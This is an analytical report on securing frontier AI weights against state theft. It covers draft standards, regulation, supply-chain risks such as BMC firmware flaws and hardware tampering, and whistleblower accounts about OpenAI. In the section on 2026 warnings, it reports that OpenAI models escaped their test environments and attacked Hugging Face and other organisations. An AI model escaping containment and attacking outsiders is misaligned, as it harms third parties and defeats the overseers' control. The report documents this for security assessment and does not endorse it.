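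The draft requires exfiltration tests, which are attempts to get information out. It doesn't specify how often a company has to run them, who should do so or how capable the simulated thief should be. A test by elite outsiders with months to prepare would meet the requirement, but an engineer sending a dummy file from one machine might too. The draft is more specific about accelerators. Before accepting a delivery, the company has to test a sample to confirm that the server can't read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These checks could catch a feature that doesn't work as the supplier promised, but they are unlikely to catch a hidden flaw that a state planted in a few units outside the sample.

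The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would make the final judgement on a building. In the government scheme for secure facilities that the draft relies on, an official accredits the site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance by comparison. This is a serious gap for outsiders, because a company could declare, without any independent check, that it complies with a standard written to stop the most capable states.

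### Work under way at NIST and RAND

Guo and Tomlinson's draft is at an earlier stage than the SL5 Standard. They compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and list the threats that AI adds. These include interception of traffic between sites and attacks on shared accelerators, which may still hold traces of one customer's data when the next customer's job starts. Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers but don't define levels of attacker or defense, so a company can use the draft to find weaknesses but has no threshold to meet.

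Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", a design in which every user and device has to prove its identity for each request. They write that it prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. This claim is hard to reconcile with their own account of firmware, which can run below the software that enforces those checks.

A separate NIST effort covers the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data center security standard, and sessions on facilities and supply chains. NIST is also preparing overlays for AI systems themselves, called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

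The same agenda lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND entitled "RAND SL3 Standard". RAND does not appear to have published the standard, so auditors can't yet check a company against it. Once published, it should be more practical than the SL5 draft, because SL3 is closer to what commercial developers can already do. But a developer that met it would still have no standard for SL4, which probably matters more when the concern is theft by a state.

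### What developers claim about themselves

Thiergart and colleagues thank the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic for contributing to this work, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse its contents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the page of the group's parent organisation, states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5 and that AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches it.

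Company statements are most informative when they name the attackers the company does not expect to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections, called ASL-3, for its Claude Opus 4 model. It aimed to stop criminal groups and other sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Its policy at the time did not cover states that specifically targeted the company, or insiders with sophisticated means or ties to a state. The measures included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on the speed of outgoing data, which are also in the SL5 draft. Anthropic itself decided that it had met its standard.

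That claim is clear but modest, since in RAND's terms it excludes attackers at OC5 and many of those at OC4. The company did not claim in its policy that it could have prevented a state from stealing those weights in 2025.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how secure a model should be once it reaches particular dangerous capabilities. A recommendation of SL4 for a future model is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that any current cluster has reached SL4.

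An assessor weighing such a statement would want to know which attackers and which copies of the weights it covers, and who checked it. A report from outside testers would add much more than a long list of measures, especially if it described what they were allowed to try. Companies have good reasons to keep the details secret, since a list of failed controls would help a thief, but they could still publish the scope of a test, the type of attacker it simulated and whether the testers reached the weights.

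### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Under the code's security chapter, developers that sign commit to stating which attackers their defences should stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but other attackers only if the developer expects them. This gives developers considerable room to decide whether they expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

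METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what a hypothetical company might write for this purpose. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its example draws mainly on the Code's security chapter. In another version, the company commits to at least the goals of SL3, with stricter requirements for riskier models. A real developer could make that commitment in good faith without promising anything about a determined state. The European Commission can ask companies to explain themselves, as it did with its information requests in August 2026, but their answers are still written evidence.

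California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers disclosing their safety practices. Companies can be penalised for false disclosures, which discourages them from misdescribing their defences. Neither law requires developers to test those defences against a simulated state attacker.

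Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which could bring in someone other than the developer to do the checking. Whether such an audit reveals anything about state attackers depends on its criteria. If it checks only whether a company followed its own framework, and that framework excludes state attackers, the audit will exclude them too. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't compel a company to run any test.

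Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* attributes part of the gap to the US government not having designated AI as critical infrastructure. The group argues that a designation would help the government develop security standards for the sector and share threat information with companies.

Binding rules may come first through government contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies but that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, have become conditions of federal contracts. The public comment period on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. If the final guidelines don't require adversarial testing, agencies could still require it in their contracts, and developers would have to allow the testing to get the work.

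## Tracing hardware, software and suppliers

Companies other than the AI developer designed, built and programmed most of the hardware and software in an AI cluster, and some of them can still change it long after delivery. An audit of the developer's controls reveals little about these companies. Supply-chain tracing is meant to establish who they are, what they could do to the cluster, and whether anyone has done it.

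Dependence, vulnerability and compromise are different things, though public discussion often confuses them. A developer depends on a supplier if it can't easily replace that supplier's parts. A part is vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker could use. It is compromised only if someone has altered it or taken control of it. Chinese-made circuit boards throughout a cluster are evidence that the developer depends on Chinese suppliers, but they don't show that China can read what the cluster computes.

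### How an assessor traces components

The assessor first lists every component, including power and cooling equipment, with the firmware version it runs, then records who made each item and where. A chip, its board and its firmware often come from different companies in different countries, so one server part can need several entries. The assessor next records everyone who can alter each item: the factory, the shipper, the firm that assembles the racks, the maintenance contractor and whoever issues updates.

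The assessor can use that record to rank each item by how close it could bring an attacker to the weights and whether it could halt the cluster. The operator then inspects or replaces the highest-ranked items. The table shows a possible ranking of five common items.

| Item | Who can change it | Access to the weights | Power to halt the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Chip maker, firmware company, server maker | High: can take over the server | High: can switch off or damage the server |
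| Optical transceiver (turns electrical signals into light for network cables) | Its maker | Moderate: may carry weights between machines, readable if unencrypted | Moderate: can break network links |
| Software library used in training | Its maintainers, and anyone who steals their publishing password | High, if it runs on machines that read the weights | High |
| Cooling controller | Its maker, maintenance contractor | Low, unless its network also reaches the servers | High |
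| Transformer | Its maker, the power company | None directly | High, and a replacement can take a long time |

Harris and Harris point out that data centers constantly need new components for maintenance, upgrades and repairs, so an operator that traced every part on opening day would have untraced ones within weeks. There are also many parts to trace. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reported in May 2026 that the number of BMC chips per rack was rising to 120. At that density, a hall with 1,000 racks would contain 120,000 BMC chips alone.

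### Bills of materials and NIST's guidance

Most of the inventory has to come from suppliers, as bills of materials. A software bill of materials lists the libraries in a program and their versions, and a hardware bill of materials does the same for the parts of a device. *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), provides a template for the hardware version. It sets out a consistent way to name components' attributes, a format for describing different types of component, and guidance on how much detail a buyer needs for a given purpose. For instance, a buyer checking for parts from a banned supplier needs different details from one checking whether a part is likely to run short.

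Suppliers' component lists are very useful when somebody discovers a flaw, since they let an operator look up which machines contain the affected part. They are weaker evidence of compromise, because suppliers write them and will leave out anything they don't know about or want to hide. An inspector can still check a board against its list, and any unlisted chip needs explaining.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which NIST issues as SP 800-161, sets out the broader procedure. It addresses the risk that products contain malicious functions, are counterfeit, or are vulnerable because of poor manufacturing and development. It divides the work among three levels of an organisation: senior leaders set the strategy, business units apply it to their own purchases, and the teams that run particular systems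 choose the controls. It also provides templates for plans and risk assessments, and a questionnaire for scoping an assessment. NIST released a fillable version of the questionnaire in December 2025.

Buyers are often told to make their main contractors pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Otherwise, an assessor may learn a lot about the company that assembled a server but nothing about the factory that made its circuit board. Buyers need enough bargaining power to insist on this, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that their position is weaker because few companies sell the key AI hardware. Even a very large developer may have to accept whatever its supplier is willing to disclose.

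Boyens and colleagues also suggest making purchases harder to target. An operator can vary delivery routes and times at random, or send critical parts to a trusted depot so that the maker doesn't know who will use them. Suppose a factory makes a million boards and one cluster buys 10,000 of them. An attacker who knows which boards are going to the cluster has to alter only one, but without that knowledge would have to alter about 300 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one into the cluster. Nearly all of those 300 would go to other customers, any of whom might notice the alteration. The largest developers will find it difficult to hide their purchases this way, though, because few other customers place such large orders.

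### What a BMC can reach

The BMC ranks near the top of any such list. Harris and Harris describe its ordinary duties as monitoring temperature, power, memory errors and network connections. In his 2026 presentation *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore shows that a single BMC login gives control of a server's keyboard, screen, power, startup and firmware.

NVIDIA tested how far an attacker could get with that access. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), a US company, that data centers commonly use. Without the source code, the team found 18 flaws and built working attacks for nine of them. From the BMC, it got into the server's main operating system without any user's password, and it showed that it could disable the check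 that the server starts only approved software. The server's disk was unencrypted.

On a machine holding weights, the same route could well have led to them, but the result depended partly on that server's configuration. If a cluster encrypts stored weights and releases the key only to machines that can prove they started correctly, the attacker faces another obstacle. An assessor would therefore want to know whether a BMC in this cluster can reach a machine that is holding unencrypted weights.

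An intruder can also hide in a BMC's firmware and survive even the replacement of the server's disks. *A Historic First*, a blog post by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, reports that the company's researchers showed in 2019 that a malicious cloud customer could leave altered BMC firmware on a rented server for the next customer to inherit. There is also a proven case of a criminal or state group doing something similar. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in 2021 in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. It faked firmware updates while remaining in place, and it could wipe the server's disks on command. However, its known purpose was destruction, and the victim was not an AI developer.

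The network diagram can also mislead an assessor. Operators usually assume that BMCs sit on their own management network, separate from server traffic. Moore explains that many boards let the BMC share the server's network port, and that an administrator can switch between the two arrangements with a command. The assessor therefore has to check the setting on the machines themselves.

### Who makes the BMCs

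Harris and Harris call BMCs the "soft underbelly" of AI server security and report that ASPEED, based in Taiwan, makes 70% of the world's BMC chips. The figure is plausible. The Taipei Times had given the same share in November 2024, in an article about the company's results, but it named no source, so the two figures may not be independent. In March 2026 DIGITIMES still described ASPEED as dominating the market, though the public part of its article gave no number. Other suppliers include Nuvoton, also of Taiwan. An assessor would need to know ASPEED's share of the BMCs in frontier AI clusters, but no public count shows it. Harris and Harris say the company's chips are in every server of Nvidia's DGX line.

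All of this is evidence of dependence. Harris and Harris expect that China is already targeting ASPEED, which is reasonable given how attractive a target it is, but they offer no public evidence that China has altered an ASPEED chip. They also warn that new ASPEED products use processor cores based on RISC-V, an open chip standard in which Chinese organisations have invested heavily, and that these cores have received very little security scrutiny. That makes undiscovered flaws more likely, but Chinese investment in a shared standard doesn't show that anyone planted them.

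### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

The best-documented BMC flaw of recent years was in software and was unrelated to the chip's origin. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a vulnerability in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that let an attacker on the network gain full administrative control without a password. It received the maximum severity score of 10. Researchers confirmed that it affected several machines, including the HPE Cray XD670, a server sold for AI training (The Hacker News, 2025). Many server makers build on AMI's software, and Eclypsium said the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers (Daily Security Review, *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*).

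AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, when no attacks were known. On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to appear there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, lists a 16 July deadline for federal agencies to apply the supplier's fix or stop using the product.

Many operators could not install AMI's fix until the company that had sold them the machine released its own version. NetApp (2025), which sells storage systems containing AMI's software, marked one group of products "Won't Fix" in May. It listed fixes for another group on 30 July, 20 weeks after AMI's release and two weeks after the federal deadline. An inventory that listed only each machine's brand would not have shown the flaw or the delay. The assessor therefore records who can update each part and how quickly they do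 so.

CISA's listing shows that attackers have used the flaw, but it does not identify them or their victims, and no public evidence connects the attacks to an AI cluster or stolen weights. Eclypsium, which has a product to sell, argues that AI data centers are likely targets and that ordinary security tools are useless once an attacker controls a BMC. The first claim is sensible, but the second is somewhat overstated. NVIDIA recommends monitoring BMC logins and firmware changes, which would be pointless if such attacks could never be detected.

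Moore scanned the public internet and identified 83,659 baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which should never be reachable from there. Of the 40,634 that responded over an old management protocol, 59% still had a password weakness that a researcher published in 2013. The protocol's specification requires the weak behaviour, so no patch can remove it. Moore then used AI models to help search 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and reported 123 confirmed findings. Frontier developers presumably keep their BMCs off the internet, so the exposure figures are weak evidence about their clusters. The firmware findings matter more, because a well-funded state could run the same kind of search and keep the results secret.

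### Power and cooling equipment

A cluster's power and cooling systems contain many small computers that get less attention than the servers. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says that power distribution units, cooling controllers, building management systems and fire-suppression controls come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. It names several Chinese firms that supply American technology companies, including Victory Giant Tech for circuit boards, Innolight for optical transceivers, and Lingyi iTech and Feilong Auto Components for liquid cooling. These names are useful for an inventory, but the report only raises the possibility of hidden surveillance or sabotage devices in such parts and documents none.

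Attackers have taken over industrial controllers without needing to tamper with them during manufacture. In November 2023, a group belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the system by hand. IAPS describes Chinese-made components as especially risky but warns that those from elsewhere may also be susceptible.

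The most serious allegation is about transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity coming into a site. Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. They cite a news story from the broadcaster CBN for this second claim and give no technical evidence.

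In 2019 a large transformer made by the Chinese company JiangSu HuaPeng was on its way to a federal power agency when US officials diverted it to Sandia National Laboratories for examination. A former White House official later said publicly that examiners had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off. The government has never published the laboratory's findings, and some specialists in industrial security have doubted the account. A transformer is mostly metal and insulation, so a remote switch would have to be in its monitoring or control electronics and would need some way to receive a command. Nobody has published a description of the device that would let an engineer check either point.

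Public evidence firmly establishes the dependence on suppliers, but not the alleged compromise of their equipment. Even if the allegation is true, it mainly concerns attacks that disrupt operations rather than steal weights. A cooling or power controller helps a thief only if it gives access to a network that leads to the servers, and an assessor can test that connection without knowing where the controller came from.

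### How a compromised library or vendor reaches the cluster

A modern training system contains thousands of software packages that the developer did not write. Installing one library usually installs many others that it needs, and all of them run with the permissions of the engineer or the machine. An attacker who gets malicious code into any of these libraries can steal passwords and access keys and later log in as a legitimate user. If the library runs on a machine that reads the weights, the attacker may not need those credentials.

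Attackers have compromised widely used machine-learning software through its supply chain. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package to the public index of Python software with the same name as a component of PyTorch, the library that many AI developers use to train models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's experimental daily build on Linux received the attacker's package in place of the real component. It collected files from their machines, including login keys, and sent them out. In December 2024 attackers broke into the automated system that builds releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and added a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The malicious code was in the finished package but not in the public source code, so a review of the source alone would have missed it.

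In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. The malicious code searched for cloud passwords and other credentials. The maintainers believed that the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used, which the same group had already compromised. Scanning code is good practice, but running the compromised scanner could have exposed a developer's publishing password.

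All three are proven compromises, but none is a known theft of frontier weights. Stolen credentials are usually the first step towards a larger theft.

Commercial vendors create a similar risk. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid a back door in a genuine update to network management software, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. Boyens and colleagues advise organisations to get updates directly from the original manufacturer or through a central process that evaluates them before use. Getting updates from the manufacturer protects against counterfeits but would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the manufacturer's own update carried the malware. Evaluation might also have missed the malware, since malicious code can stay inactive until after deployment.

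A break-in at a vendor doesn't always mean that its products are unsafe. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German supplier of power equipment for data centers. The attackers reached account, financial and banking data. Lee classes the attack as both ransomware and a supply chain attack, but stolen bank records are not evidence that anyone altered the equipment. In other cases, the stolen data does help later attackers. Moore lists a 2021 ransomware breach that leaked the source code of AMI's MegaRAC, which made it much easier for anyone with a copy to look for flaws.

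An AI developer also takes in data and models from outside. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* summarises NIST's draft guidelines, which cover attackers who corrupt training data or pre-trained models. The draft treats this mainly as a threat to the reliability of the resulting models. For weight theft, the file format matters more, because some older formats let a model file run code on the machine that loads it.

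An assessor can check several defences fairly quickly. The developer can specify the exact version of every library, compare each file's cryptographic fingerprint with an approved one, and keep its own copies so that machines never download from the public index. It can also wait some days before adopting a new release, since outsiders usually discover careless attacks quickly. These defences would not stop a patient state that slipped a subtle flaw into a version the developer then approved.

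### How much inspecting a sample can find

Operators who distrust their hardware often propose to inspect it on arrival. Suppose an attacker has altered 50 of the 10,000 boards in a shipment, and an inspector who always recognises an altered board checks 100 at random. Each board has a 99.5% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 100 are clean is roughly 0.995^100, or about 60%. This leaves the inspector only about a 40% chance of finding an altered board. Raising that to 95% would require checking about 580 boards.

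Real inspections are less likely to find an altered board, because the inspector will overlook some alterations. If the inspector recognises an altered board only half the time, the chance of finding one in a sample of 100 falls to about 22%. A careful attacker can lower that chance further by altering fewer boards.

| Altered boards out of 10,000 | Chance that a perfect inspection of 100 finds at least one |
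|---|---|
| 500 | More than 99% |
| 50 | About 40% |
| 5 | About 5% |
| 1 | 1% |

Sampling is thus good at catching a factory that alters a large share of its boards, but nearly useless against an attacker who needs to alter only one board in the right place. Checking every board for visible differences may be affordable, but the most thorough examinations destroy the chip, so they can't be done on the chips that go into the cluster.

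Harris and Harris also conclude that screening helps but is inadequate against an attacker with China's resources and control over manufacturing. They point to sabotage and surveillance techniques that their sources described but that they could not publish. The redacted techniques may be as effective as they suggest, but the arithmetic alone shows that a clean sample can't prove the whole shipment is clean.

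### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

An October 2018 report in Bloomberg Businessweek showed how hard it is to prove that someone has altered hardware. The article said that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added during manufacture to server boards for Supermicro, an American server company. According to the article, which relied on 17 unnamed sources, the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

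Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards, including the kind described in the article, and announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg did not withdraw the story, and in 2021 it published a longer one with further allegations about Supermicro products and more sources, some of them named. Supermicro rejected that account as well.

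After eight years, nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards, although the original claim was that many companies had received them and several had discovered them. This doesn't disprove the story, because examining a sample has the limits described above and investigators who found a spying device might want to keep it secret. Confirming it convincingly would require an altered board, a record of who had held it since it left the factory, and examinations by more than one laboratory comparing it with Supermicro's original design. Without that evidence, the story shows at most that such an operation is plausible.

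The Supermicro allegation has nevertheless entered the literature as an established case. Lee refers to "the 2018 Supermicro supply chain attack" as an incident involving actors in China and does not mention the denials. An assessor who counted citations would find growing support for the claim, although the physical evidence has not changed. The transformer allegation has spread in much the same way, with reports repeating anonymous or untested accounts and other writers then citing those reports.

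### Is full control of the supply chain necessary?

A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mining of its minerals to final assembly and installation. The official likened superintelligence to weapons of mass destruction and based this claim on the standards for building them. Harris and Harris accept the standard in principle but concede that perfect security is impossible and that moving supply chains to the US or its allies would take years.

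The view has some force, because full control would remove many opportunities to tamper with parts, and no test can prove that a complex chip contains nothing hidden. But "guaranteed" is too strong. MegaRAC came from an American company, and its flaw was apparently an ordinary programming mistake. A foreign service could also recruit employees at a state-run factory. Control of mines would reduce dependence by protecting the supply of parts in a crisis, but it is even harder to justify as a protection for weights, since raw minerals can't carry a listening device. Harris and Harris may know of a way in which minerals matter for spying, but the public text doesn't describe one.

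Cheaper measures each deal with part of the problem. Buying from several suppliers is a standard recommendation, and Harris and Harris want it to extend to firmware. Boyens and colleagues explain that with varied components, a compromise affects only some of the infrastructure and the buyer can switch to another source. This works well against denial but can make theft easier. If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, a cluster built from one supplier's equipment has a 10% chance of being entirely affected. With three suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised, which may be all a thief needs, rises to about 27%. Using several suppliers therefore protects the weights only if no single supplier's machines can reach all of them, or if an attacker has to defeat equipment from two suppliers in succession.

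Attestation helps an operator detect altered firmware. When a machine starts, a protected chip calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware and signs it, and another computer compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. In June 2026 ASPEED (2026) announced a range of products with Caliptra, an open security design intended for this purpose. That is a company's claim about new products, and clusters already in service will contain older chips for years. Attestation would probably have caught an implant that replaced genuine firmware, but the vulnerable MegaRAC firmware would have passed because it was genuine. Attestation also can't detect an extra component that it doesn't measure, and an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat some of the protected hardware it relies on.

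Some designs aim to keep the weights safe even when a component is compromised. RAND proposes dividing a secure inference site into strictly separate partitions, connecting them with devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction, and mathematically verifying the protocols between them. The SL5 draft's hardware cap on outgoing data has a similar purpose. If a compromised BMC can send out only a small amount of data each day, an attacker who controls it may still be able to shut the server down but will struggle to remove terabytes of weights.

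This seems the best use of limited money, because the operator has to establish trust in a few simple devices at the boundaries instead of in every chip. It also gives an assessor something to measure. The boundary devices need the strictest tracing and, if possible, closely supervised manufacture, which is far more practical for a few dozen units than for 120,000 BMCs. The cap also has to cover every way out, because, as IAPS points out, a thief could move weights through the management network or a covert channel as well as the main network. A limit on the main connection would achieve little if the BMCs had their own unrestricted connection.

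## What employees and whistleblowers report

Tracing suppliers shows who could alter a cluster's parts, but not whether anyone fixes a flaw after finding it. That depends on decisions inside the company, and outsiders rarely see the records. Employees know which warnings remain unanswered, which controls their colleagues bypass to meet deadlines, and which manager postponed a fix. An audit that samples only closed cases can miss all of this.

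### Two unrepaired flaws at OpenAI

The most specific public testimony about access to weights comes from Harris and Harris's interview with an unnamed former OpenAI researcher. He told them he had known of several critical vulnerabilities. The public report redacts most of what one of them allowed, but leaves visible that it could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He later learned of another, which red teamers had found and staff had logged in internal documents and on Slack. He judged that it would have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers undetected.

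Together, the flaws would have let a thief access the file and take it out. A spy on the staff could have used both, and perhaps an outsider who had taken over an employee's account could have too. The researcher said that security teams and management had been warned about the flaws but left them unaddressed for months. Perrigo mentions a Slack report about only one of the flaws. Staff may have reported the other by a different route, but it isn't clear what the company knew about it, or when.

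If the account is right, the company's testing found the flaw and the failure came afterwards. Another penetration test might have found the same flaw without showing that management already knew about it. An assessor who hears such an account can ask for the original test report and the dates when the repair was assigned and checked.

The published account doesn't say that anyone used the flaws. Harris and Harris argue that if two consultants had heard of them, China probably had too. Defenders should plan for that possibility, but it is a guess, since a researcher who confides in advisers to the US government may be careful with everyone else. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated, which neither confirmed nor denied that the flaws had existed. The redactions make a precise answer difficult, because the company said it couldn't tell exactly what the claims referred to.

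### Claims that states have already taken weights

Other insiders told Harris and Harris, during an earlier investigation from 2022 to early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that thieves were taking American AI developments "on a routine basis".

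The public versions don't identify a stolen model, a date or a thief, or explain how the insiders knew. The joke shows what staff suspected. Harris and Harris write that later events justified these concerns, and cite phishing messages to OpenAI employees, a Google engineer who took AI trade secrets, and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. These cases show that American technology companies are targets, but none is a theft of frontier weights. The brothers also told Perrigo that they had learned of an attack on an AI data center in which someone stole intellectual property, but they didn't say publicly what was stolen.

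Some of the testimony passed through several people before it was published. According to one Washington Times story, a lab's security official told an AI worker that the lab wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model on public leaderboards matched its own. This would be poor reasoning, since a spy service has good reason to hide what it has stolen. But an insider relayed the conversation to Edouard Harris, who relayed it to the newspaper. If the official actually said "we have no sign of theft so far", the qualification could easily have been lost in the retelling.

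The brothers' own experience is better evidence because it is first-hand. They say that as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, contacts were updating them on labs' confidential training runs. This shows that staff talked too freely, although the leaks concerned know-how rather than weights.

Harris and Harris think security is poor because most lab executives underestimate how effective state espionage can be. One former OpenAI researcher disagreed. He thought OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because they expected the government to do little about bad security and expected to lose power and glory if they fell behind in the race. He stressed that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

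He didn't dispute that security was poor, and he believed China had probably penetrated the company. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Intelligence briefings might persuade an executive who underestimates the threat, but would probably not sway one who has already considered it and chosen to prioritize speed. If the dissenter is right, penalties or contract terms would work better.

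### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known witness to use his own name, worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 in which he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

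OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that it had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that his supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He said that when he pressed the company to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

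OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Outsiders can't settle whether the memo played a part in his dismissal without the personnel file. Even the file wouldn't show whether the weights were safe, because the dismissal could have been fair or unfair whether or not his memo was right.

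The article in The Star connects the memo to a breach in early 2023. A hacker read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal forum, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI. The incident supports Aschenbrenner's concern about algorithmic secrets better than his concern about weights. In his later essay, Situational Awareness, he calls for protecting algorithmic secrets immediately, and weights especially as artificial general intelligence approaches, though he warns that protecting weights takes years of preparation.

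By the time he spoke publicly he had a grievance, but he wrote the memo before the company had punished him. He told Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he didn't want to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which suggests money wasn't his main motive. Fortune (2025) reported that he has since turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. That gives him a financial interest in his more recent forecasts about AI, but it can't have influenced a memo from 2023.

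### Warnings made public in 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in September 2026, draws on documents. Two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring and securing its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The workers said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

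Reporters saw the messages, which the employees wrote before the attack, so hindsight can't have shaped them. The messages are good evidence that executives put a release date ahead of a security warning. But the warning was about what models might do during tests, and a company that monitors its models badly could still guard its weights well.

The same article reports that independent researchers found bugs exposing employees' internal messages, OpenAI's code and users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded them, while the company said it took immediate action on the flaws they raised. Dated emails and repair records could show which account is correct. Access to code and messages could help a thief find a route to the weights, but the researchers didn't claim to have reached the weights themselves.

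*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, traces such complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people said staff had told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. For instance, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders cared more about speed than security, even against the country's greatest adversaries.

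An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. According to NDTV, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. A move that large suggests OpenAI accepted it had a serious problem. People who left before August may therefore be describing weaknesses that no longer exist.

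### Why agreement between witnesses can mislead

All these accounts describe a company that put speed before security, which makes the general pattern credible. But the number of witnesses is uncertain, because most are anonymous and the same person could have spoken to Harris and Harris, The New York Times and Reuters.

The witnesses also selected themselves to some extent. Harris and Harris drew on a network of contacts in labs and national security agencies that they had built over four years, and people worried about security have more reason to talk to them than people who think it is fine. Selection can also hide problems, because the people who know about the worst flaws may have the most to lose by speaking. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

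Most of the detailed public complaints concern OpenAI. Its security may be worse than its competitors', or it may get more press coverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, told The New York Times that other AI companies were not much better. That is one person's opinion, but an assessor shouldn't treat silence from another lab's staff as a sign that its weights are safe.

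One way to check for bias is to compare people with different interests. When Harris and Harris did this on a separate question, whether humans might lose control of advanced AI, they found no noticeable difference between researchers with a financial interest in frontier labs and those without one. A similar comparison of current employees, people who left on good terms and people the company dismissed would help show how much grievance affects their accounts of security.

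### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services often grade the source of a report separately from the information in it. NATO's scale uses a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
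| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

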